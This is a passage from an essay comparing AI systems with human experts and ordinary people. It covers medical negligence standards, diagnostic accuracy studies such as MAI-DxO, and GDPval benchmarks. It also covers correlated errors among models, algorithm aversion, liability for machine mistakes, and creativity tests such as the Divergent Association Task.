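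MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* quotes a second rule from the direction. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors skilled in the same field accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1985), the House of Lords held that a patient can't win just by finding competent experts who think the decision was wrong, if equally competent experts think it was reasonable. It also isn't enough that an operation later turns out to have been unnecessary.

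This second rule lets a profession largely set its own standard. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test”* (1995) argues that the courts should take back control over what a doctor owes a patient, and they have since done so in part. After the Bolitho case of 1997, a court may reject professional opinion that it finds logically indefensible, as PastPaperHero's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* explains. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court stopped using the Bolam test for informed consent, according to Wikipedia's article on the case. Doctors must now tell patients about risks that would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, even if most doctors would not mention them. Neither change requires doctors to be as skilled as the best in their profession.

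Under the legal standard set by Bolam, a doctor who investigates sensibly but misses a rare disease has not been negligent, even though an exam or an AI benchmark would count the miss as an error. So a doctor who gives fewer correct answers than a machine may still meet the professional standard.

### How often accepted experts are wrong

Licensed doctors make many mistakes. Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults, or roughly 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. They combined three studies in which reviewers read patients' records and looked for missed chances to make the right diagnosis in time.

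Doctors do much worse on harder cases. In a study summarised by M3 Global Research, Peter Brodeur and colleagues (2026) compared doctors with a language model on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. Early in the visit, when little information was available, the doctors named the correct diagnosis or a very close one about 50% to 55% of the time, according to a news report quoted by Human Progress. The model did so about 67% of the time.

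In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested 21 general doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, on still harder cases. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them partly because they are difficult and instructive. The doctors made 764 diagnoses. On average they were right 19.9% of the time, and the best of them was right 41% of the time. They would probably do better in ordinary practice, where most patients have ordinary illnesses and doctors can consult books and colleagues, so an expert's error rate means little without a description of the cases.

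Experts also disagree about the same evidence. In 2015 Joann Elmore and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to read slides of 60 breast biopsies each, and compared their answers with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists agreed with the consensus about 75% of the time overall, 96% of the time for invasive cancer, and only 48% of the time for atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). A machine that disagreed with the specialists on half the atypia slides would be about as good as the pathologists who already read them, even though it would look unreliable.

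Skill in one field also transfers poorly to others. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chessboard for five seconds and asked them to rebuild the position. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage almost vanished when the pieces were placed at random. The master had learned the patterns of chess and did not have a better memory in general. Doctors divide medicine into specialties because it is too large for one person to master, as Nori and colleagues point out. A cardiologist who knows little about skin disease is still considered an expert.

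### What makes the errors tolerable

People don't rely on a single expert's judgement for everything. A general practitioner who suspects cancer sends the patient to an oncologist, who orders the specialised tests. A patient can ask for a second opinion, which helps as long as the second doctor doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Junior doctors work under supervision before they practise alone, and hospitals review cases that went badly. Passing a written exam is only one of several conditions for being trusted with patients.

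Much of this depends on experts knowing when a case is beyond them. A less skilled doctor who recognises hard cases and refers them can serve patients better than a more skilled one who doesn't. In an invented example, a doctor sees 100 patients, 90 with routine problems and 10 with very hard ones. The doctor is right about 95% of the routine cases and 20% of the hard ones, so on average 87.5 patients get a correct diagnosis. If the doctor recognises eight of the hard cases and refers them to specialists who are right 80% of the time, the average rises to 92.3. To do as well without referring anyone, the doctor would have to get 68% of the hard cases right instead of 20%.

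This is a fairly complete description of an ordinary expert who is good enough. Such an expert is right most of the time on the usual cases in one field, makes reasonable mistakes, and knows when to hand a case over, but does not have to solve the hardest cases alone. Whether a machine should be allowed the same margin of error is a separate question, but its performance can already be compared with that of working professionals.

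### AI and experienced professionals

Language models have done very well on medical licensing exams. Nori and colleagues warn that such exams can overstate a model's competence, because each question supplies all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. Human candidates who pass have also spent years training with real patients.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to real work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, including law, nursing, accounting and film editing. Professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other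 professionals in the same occupation compared a model's product with the human one, without being told which was which.

When the benchmark came out, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) examines the leading figure by December 2025, which was 70.9%. A later update put the top model at roughly 74%, and newer models have probably gone higher. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test, now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. But these are Elo ratings, which compare the models with one another and do not show how often a professional would have done better. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time.

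The percentages count ties in the model's favour, so a model could score 50% and still lose more comparisons than it wins. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If one product in every pair were truly better and each grader spotted it equally often, each grader would be right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. A model whose work was always better would therefore win only about 82% of comparisons. This calculation ignores ties, and some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste, but it suggests that 74% may be closer to the maximum than it looks.

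GDPval's human standard is higher than a licensing body's. The researchers chose people with strong records of promotion and recognition, so a model that usually lost to them might still be as good as a barely competent newcomer. However, comparing two pieces of work doesn't show whether either is acceptable. Two legal briefs might both be usable, or even the better one might contain an error that loses the case. To set a pass mark, an examiner would have to ask the graders whether they would have accepted the work from a qualified colleague.

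The tasks also leave out much of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models the full context in one request, whereas a professional often has to find out what the client needs. An accountant, for example, may earn most of the fee by noticing that the client asked for the wrong spreadsheet. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. The researchers also excluded physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, on private personal data, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

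### AI and doctors

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is given a test in which it must gather the facts itself. Most earlier medical systems received all the information at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work.

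Each simulated case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or the AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a realistic result so a missing result doesn't give a clue. A third model marks the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a mark of 4 or more counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same.

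On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On a set of more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

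The 2025 version of the study forbade physicians to look anything up. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that this took away textbooks, colleagues and feedback, the ordinary resources of medical practice. In the *Science* study, physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. The objection was right that reference materials matter, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap.

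Colleagues might close much more of the gap, because the physicians were generalists working alone and the simulation gave them no way to refer a patient. In real life, a general practitioner would be expected to refer cases like these to a specialist, and under Bolam might be negligent not to. So the 36% measures how well generalists do a job that they would normally hand over. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team. Microsoft uses the stronger comparison for its long-term goal, "medical superintelligence", which it defines as outperforming the best health systems that people now run, but the study does not test that. The emergency cases are better evidence for the narrower claim that the system diagnoses better than individual generalists, because generalists see more patients like those.

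The orchestration may matter less than the headline suggests. Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian article on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with just a short prompt. MAI-DxO raised that by about four points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case. It helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, but on the emergency cases that model scored about 85% with or without it. A general-purpose model, which can also write a contract or a computer program, already had much of the diagnostic skill. A specialist physician has comparable depth in one field but far less breadth.

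The hard cases included no healthy patients and none with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system would find a disease that wasn't there, or whether it does equally well with everyday illness. A doctor who diagnosed a rare disease in every tired patient would do a lot of harm, even if that doctor did well on the journal's cases. The test also couldn't show whether the system would pass a case to someone else when it reached its limits. A study by Arya Rao and colleagues, described in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), gives some reason to worry about this. The models in that study were accurate about the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities beforehand, the stage at which a doctor has to admit uncertainty.

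A correct diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's work. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made this point about the Boston emergency study in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. The model gave a second opinion from records and did not make decisions in real time or manage a patient. TechSpot notes that it was given no images, sounds or body language to assess. A doctor has to notice that a patient is frightened or is hiding how much they drink, agree on a treatment the patient will follow, and take responsibility for the result.

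Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will talk to the system as well as receiving their normal care, and researchers will compare its advice with the doctors'. Some of those patients will have nothing seriously wrong with them, so researchers can begin to measure how often the system raises false alarms, which they could not do with the hard cases.

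## Should machines be allowed the same imperfections?

Professions forgive their members many mistakes, and Alan Turing thought machines deserved a similar allowance. In a 1947 talk quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he asked for "fair play" and said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

He had results in mathematical logic in mind. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some people conclude that mathematicians can do something no machine can, because they seem to see that certain unprovable statements are true. Turing's answer goes roughly like this:

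1. A machine that never gives a wrong mathematical answer must sometimes give no answer at all.
2. The theorems that force this silence don't apply to a machine that is allowed an occasional wrong answer.
3. Human mathematicians blunder when they try out new techniques, so they aren't infallible either.
4. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that the machine must do worse than the mathematician.

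The physicist Roger Penrose rejects Turing's view. He thinks mathematicians have access to mathematical truth itself, so their occasional mistakes don't matter to the argument. Even if Turing was right, he showed only that intelligence is compatible with some error, without saying how much.

Turing (1950) also considered the reverse case, in which a man pretends to be a computer. The man's slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude from this that he can't think.

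### When the test causes the failure

A machine can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability the test is meant to measure. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies an old distinction from linguistics to such cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats in mid-air. They apparently expect the object to fall, and drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands.

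Something similar happened to language models in a test of grammar. In the sentence "The dogs that the girl that the boys know feeds bark", "bark" has to agree with "dogs" and "feeds" with "girl", despite the words in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled such nested sentences better than language models. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen.

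Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use this case to illustrate "auxiliary oversight", the bias of assuming that every failure shows a missing ability and overlooking other causes, such as unclear instructions or too little time to reason. They also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", the bias of denying that a machine has an ability because it doesn't work the way a person does. They argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, even if no human adds that way, but a model with only a huge table of memorised sums can't, because it would fail on new ones. They also notice that researchers often explain away language models' successes but rarely their failures.

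A machine's defenders can always think of another excuse, but researchers can check an excuse by removing the supposed obstacle and testing again. When Lampinen did this, the failure disappeared. In the 1970s, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky to test whether chimpanzees fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

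Firestone gives a similar example for machines. The image-recognition networks of the 2010s struggled to tell whether two simple shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers, so Firestone reasonably concludes that those networks lacked the ability.

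Giving people and machines the same conditions is a good default. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. But identical treatment isn't always fair. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, because the same reward wouldn't motivate all three.

People can also misjudge the human side of the comparison. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Firestone suggests that people who scoff at a machine's errors may be picturing a skilled human in favourable conditions. Denying that a machine is intelligent because it isn't Einstein is an extreme version of this mistake.

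### A pass may mean less from a machine

The first argument for a stricter standard is that a machine's exam result is weaker evidence than a person's. Human abilities tend to go together, so a person's pass is also evidence of skills that the exam didn't test. A machine with uneven abilities may pass and still lack skills that almost every human candidate has.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives two reasons why a machine's score on a human test may not mean what a person's score would. The machine doesn't belong to the population on which psychologists calibrated the test, so its score may not predict the other abilities that it would predict in a person. The trait that the test measures in people may also not exist in the same form in the machine. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), a study of tests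 for sexism, racism and morality, concludes that nobody should assume a test is valid for language models just because it is valid for people. It recommends testing models on tasks close to their real use.

One possible reply is that models' abilities are correlated too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two studies in which models' scores on different tests had average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 across one set of benchmarks, but a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge.

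High correlations don't rescue the inference, though, because they only compare models with other models. Here is an invented example:

| Score on a law exam | Client interviews that a person handles well | Client interviews that a model handles well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| 80% | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |

Exam scores and interviewing skill rise together in both humans and models. But an employer who used the human figures to predict how well a model that scored 80% would interview would expect nine good interviews and get five.

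I think this argument succeeds, but it supports a broader test rather than a higher pass mark. A model could score 100% on the law exam without showing that it can interview a client. Requiring a top lawyer's exam score would therefore help much less than watching the model conduct some interviews.

### Copies share their mistakes

Suppose three doctors review each case at a hospital. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

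3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the reviewers are three copies of one system and always give the same answer, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the hospital gains nothing from the extra two. To match three independent doctors, such a system would have to be wrong in only 2.8% of cases, so it would need to be between three and four times as accurate as each doctor.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes, and the exact pattern of overlap matters:

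| How the three reviewers' errors overlap | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.8% |
| All three share the same 4 errors per 100 cases, and no others overlap | 4% |
| They answer as one on 39% of cases and independently on the rest | 5.6% |
| Completely | 10% |
| Each pair shares a different 4 errors per 100 cases | 12% |

In the last row, the vote does worse than any single reviewer. Each reviewer is wrong on ten cases in a hundred, but in twelve cases two of them are wrong together.

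Recent measurements suggest that using models from different companies helps only a little with this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give one third. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

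The overlap was greater still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote did worse than the best model partly because weaker models outvoted it. People also fall for tempting wrong answers, so neither study shows that humans would share fewer errors.

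Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, does estimate a human figure. Nine models from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. On average, the errors of two models had a correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

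9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

So the nine judges counted as only about two independent ones. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would count as fewer than 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of people count as about 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on this and two similar tasks. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people can hardly be wrong together when their own majority defines the right answer.

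Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all miss only 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those 17 right. But 17 is a small number, and a few of the problems may have had a wrong answer key or a correct answer that the automatic marker didn't recognise.

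Shared errors can also repeatedly affect the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably weak candidates whom good human recruiters would have rejected too.

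People also share mistakes. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, so a second opinion would have repeated the first. The usual cause is a bacterium, and it took years to persuade doctors of this. By contrast, a developer who finds a fault in a model can sometimes correct every copy at once. But the developer has to find the fault first, and asking a second copy of the model won't help with that.

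### Knowing when to stop and ask

A machine may also carry on confidently when a sensible person would ask for help. This weakness could matter more than average accuracy, as it could for doctors who don't refer hard cases. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, among their ten faculties, but they say existing tests cover it poorly.

Disagreement between models can be a sign of error. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong about 37% of the time. But an organisation that sent every disputed item to a person would hand over 68% of the work and still miss the errors in the unanimous answers.

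Machines may answer questions they should leave blank partly because developers reward them for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so a model always does at least as well by guessing. An examiner can remove this incentive by giving one point for a right answer, zero for a blank and minus three for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 75%.

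A machine that declined to answer below that level would be staying silent, as in step 1 of Turing's argument. It would answer fewer questions than a machine with a lower threshold, but many employers would prefer it. People are often overconfident too, so a fair comparison would score human experts by the same rule.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a regulator can take away the doctor's licence. When a machine makes the mistake, the blame could fall on its developer, the organisation that used it or the person supervising it. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Many people had helped to design and run the car, but only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged. She pleaded guilty to endangerment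 in 2023.

The law can assign responsibility without requiring the machine to be perfect. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A hospital and a software company can likewise agree in advance who will pay for a wrong diagnosis. Greater skill would make such errors rarer but would not settle who is liable for them.

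### How much error people forgive

In practice, people often forgive machines less than they forgive one another. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between the forecasts of a statistical model and those of a human. In some of the experiments, the forecasts used business students' applications to predict how well they would do. Participants earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

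Later work supports this finding but narrows it. Benedikt Berger and colleagues reported in 2021 that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. Once people had seen the advisers err, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human, but the difference disappeared if they saw that the algorithm could learn. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

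In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a very small amount. So the aversion to imperfect models doesn't seem to be a settled view about how accurate a machine must be.

Self-driving cars raise the same issue with lives at stake. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. The answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them equally. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so by that standard a self-driving fleet covering the same miles could cause at most 8,000 to 10,000 deaths. People would reject a fleet that caused 32,000, although it would save 8,000 lives a year.

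Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) traced demands for extremely safe self-driving cars partly to algorithm aversion and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. An excellent driver has a good reason to refuse a car that drives only slightly better than average, but many people who think they are excellent drivers are wrong. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would usually lead to more deaths than introducing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers.

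These studies show what people will accept, which isn't always what they should accept. In Dietvorst's experiments, people who avoided the better forecaster were likely to earn less, so their strictness was a mistake even by their own standards. A hospital has a much better reason to reject a diagnostic system if all the system's copies miss the same disease.

### Calling a machine intelligent and relying on it

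Much of the dispute goes away once people separate whether a system is intelligent from whether to rely on it for a particular job. Intelligence depends on what the system can do. The decision to rely on it also depends on how much harm its errors would do and whether anyone would catch them. A surgeon who has been awake for thirty hours is still intelligent, but a hospital has good reason to keep that surgeon out of the operating theatre. Similarly, a machine's error can be a good reason not to use it for a job, even if the error doesn't count against its intelligence.

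The two decisions also need different evidence. Burnell and colleagues say cognitive tests can't replace tests of the actual work a system will do.

Shared errors and unclear responsibility are reasons to be cautious about relying on a machine, but they don't count against its intelligence. If a thousand copies of a good mathematician all made the same slip, each copy would still be a good mathematician. The argument about exams matters both for deciding whether to rely on a machine and for judging its intelligence, because anyone who reads too much into a score will misjudge what the machine can do. A failure to recognise hard cases also matters for both if metacognition is part of intelligence, as Burnell and colleagues think.

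Which errors are acceptable also depends on the job. A pharmacy that uses a machine to check prescriptions may want it to make fewer errors than the best pharmacist, but doesn't need it to invent drugs. A mathematician looking for new ideas might be happy with a machine whose suggestions are wrong nine times out of ten, if the tenth is original and easy to check.

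## Is originality part of general intelligence, and how does AI compare with people?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretension to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every computer, and general intelligence requires originality, no computer can have general intelligence.

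Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 by doubting that people could be sure of their own originality, since their "original" work might only have developed from what a teacher taught them. He also restated her objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't worked out carefully what to expect. An essay from the University of Birmingham calls this restatement peculiar, and it does seem to miss her point, because a machine can surprise someone without originating anything, as a car does when it won't start.

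Turing's other suggestion, a machine that learns, is a better answer. Engineers choose a language model's training data and method, but they don't tell it how to prove a particular theorem, and usually couldn't. A model that proves a new theorem has therefore done something nobody knew how to order it to do. People supplied most of what it learned from, but people also learn most of what they know from other people.

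### Which kinds of originality ordinary people have

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Alfred Russel Wallace thought of natural selection without knowing that Charles Darwin already had. Wallace wasn't the first to have the idea, but having it took just as much intelligence as if Darwin had never lived. Whether someone is first depends partly on what other people have done, so it is a poor measure of the mind that produced the idea.

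Boden also distinguished three ways of reaching a new idea:

| Way | What the thinker does | Everyday example | Famous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining | Joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | A child says that a bald man has a barefoot head | Shakespeare describes sleep as knitting up a frayed sleeve |
| Exploring | Finds new possibilities within existing rules or a style | A guitarist improvises a blues solo | Bach writes preludes and fugues in every key |
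| Transforming | Changes the rules, so that ideas which were impossible become possible | Children playing tag decide that a caught player can be freed | Mathematicians drop Euclid's rule about parallel lines and find new geometries |

Ordinary people combine and explore ideas all the time. They also transform them on a small scale, and occasionally on a large one. When deaf children in Nicaragua first came together in special schools in the 1970s and 1980s, they created a sign language with its own grammar, although no single child invented it. But very few individuals change the rules of a science or an art.

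Chen and colleagues argue that a definition of general intelligence should not set a standard that most humans fail. If they are right, the definition cannot require history-making ideas, but it can still require everyday originality. Someone who never had a useful idea of their own, even about how to rearrange a kitchen, would seem to lack something other people have.

Everyday originality is harder to verify in a machine than in a person. Someone who thinks of a clever use for a broken umbrella has probably never read about it. But a language model has been trained on a large share of all published text, so an idea that looks new may come from its training data. An examiner can avoid this problem by inventing fresh problems, or by training a model only on knowledge from before some discovery and testing whether it can make the discovery itself.

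### Explainers and excellent students

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *Creative Blocks* (2012) that the core of general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that extrapolating from data never amounts to this. He gives the example that for decades every year he saw began with "19", yet he wasn't surprised when the years began with "20", because he understood how calendars work.

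Deutsch thinks all people create explanations, so ordinary people meet his requirement, not only geniuses. A child who works out what a word means, for example, has guessed what other people are thinking and tested the guess. It is harder to tell whether a machine meets the requirement. A language model can also explain why 2000 follows 1999, but Deutsch could reply that it is repeating an explanation that people created. The only way to settle the matter would be to give the model a problem that nobody has yet explained.

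Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, sets a higher standard in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He was a straight-A student who could predict the exam questions, and was shocked to find as a doctoral student that he was a mediocre researcher. He thinks AI developers are building "very obedient students" of the same kind, and contrasts them with Copernicus, who proposed that the earth goes round the sun when all the knowledge of his day was against it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo astonished experts with its 37th move in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Wolf considers even that move a good student's answer to a problem defined by the rules, and thinks the Einstein-level achievement would have been inventing Go.

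Wolf also wrote that language models had not generated any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 make that claim hard to defend. They don't refute his main argument, because he expected elegant AI proofs soon and said they wouldn't count as paradigm shifts.

However, Wolf's argument gives no reason to say that an excellent student isn't generally intelligent. By his own account, he was a student who could invent only useless variations on known theories, and he obviously had general intelligence. His essay responds to a prediction that AI would squeeze a century of discoveries into five to ten years, and it gives a reason to doubt that excellent students alone could do that.

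Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties and say that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They would instead test cognitive flexibility, world knowledge and problem solving. They compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, so it would need no more of these abilities than those adults have.

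A person can have all three abilities and still have few ideas, as Wolf did. There is some evidence that the same could happen in machines. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) scored 83 models on 67 sets of creative tasks, from brainstorming to jokes. A single underlying factor, related to general knowledge and reasoning but separable from both, accounted for 81.5% of the variation between models across six areas. Telling a model to "be creative" raised its scores far more than letting it reason at length did. A judge who follows Burnell and colleagues would be wise to add some creative work to the tests.

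### Ten unrelated words

Most large comparisons with people measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied answers to an open-ended problem. The Divergent Association Task, which takes about two minutes, asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Names and technical terms are not allowed. A computer represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the company the word keeps in ordinary text, and calculates how similar the words are in each of the 45 possible pairs:

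score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of the 45 pairs)

Kent Hubert and colleagues reported in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024) that GPT-4 outscored people on average on this and two other creativity tasks. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 100,000 people. GPT-4 again beat the human average, but no model released by June 2025 beat the average of the more creative half.

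This is a less clear win for creative people than it sounds, because the average of the top half is a demanding standard. If scores follow a bell curve, it lies at about the 79th percentile. With its randomness turned up, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72% of the human scores but still below that average. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers averaged all of a model's valid answers but chose the most creative people by their scores on the same test. Some of those people were probably lucky and would do worse on a second attempt.

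A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Dawei Wang, Difang Huang and colleagues compared about 10,000 people with nine models. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) reports that both groups had an average score of about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and the models' only from 70 to 85. According to a 2025 summary by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the best people scored far higher than every model.

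Newer models haven't clearly changed how AI compares with people. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 26,585 people, whose average score was 80.86. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. The published regression implies that Kimi 2.6 averaged about 83.5, which would beat roughly 65% of people. For a GPT model of the size the researchers assume for GPT-5.4, the fitted score is only about 75.

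The human average was about 77 in Hubert's study, 79 in Wang's and 81 in Zhuo's. A machine that scored 80 would count as more creative than the average person in the first two studies and less creative in the third.

The test may also reveal little about originality. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that it mainly captures novelty, and compares models with a program that picks random words from a dictionary. Such a program can produce very different words without having any ideas. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sameh Said-Metwaly and colleagues found that even among people, the correlation between divergent thinking and creative achievement is only about 0.18, so the tests account for about 3% of the variation in achievement.

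Beaty and colleagues also gave people and models five of the same creative tasks, and the best person still outscored the best model. But the best human score depends on how many people are tested, so a claim that the best human still wins should state that number. If scores follow the bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9.

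### Good answers that are all alike

Models give much less varied answers than people. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, whereas the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. When Wang's team randomly drew 1,000 words from people's answers and 1,000 from models' answers, the human sample contained 577 different words and the model sample 181.

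Different companies' AI models may be becoming more alike in their creative answers. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, asked 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 for unusual uses of everyday objects. They measured how much the answers from different companies' models differed in meaning, on a scale where zero means identical. The average difference fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On a hundred open-ended requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

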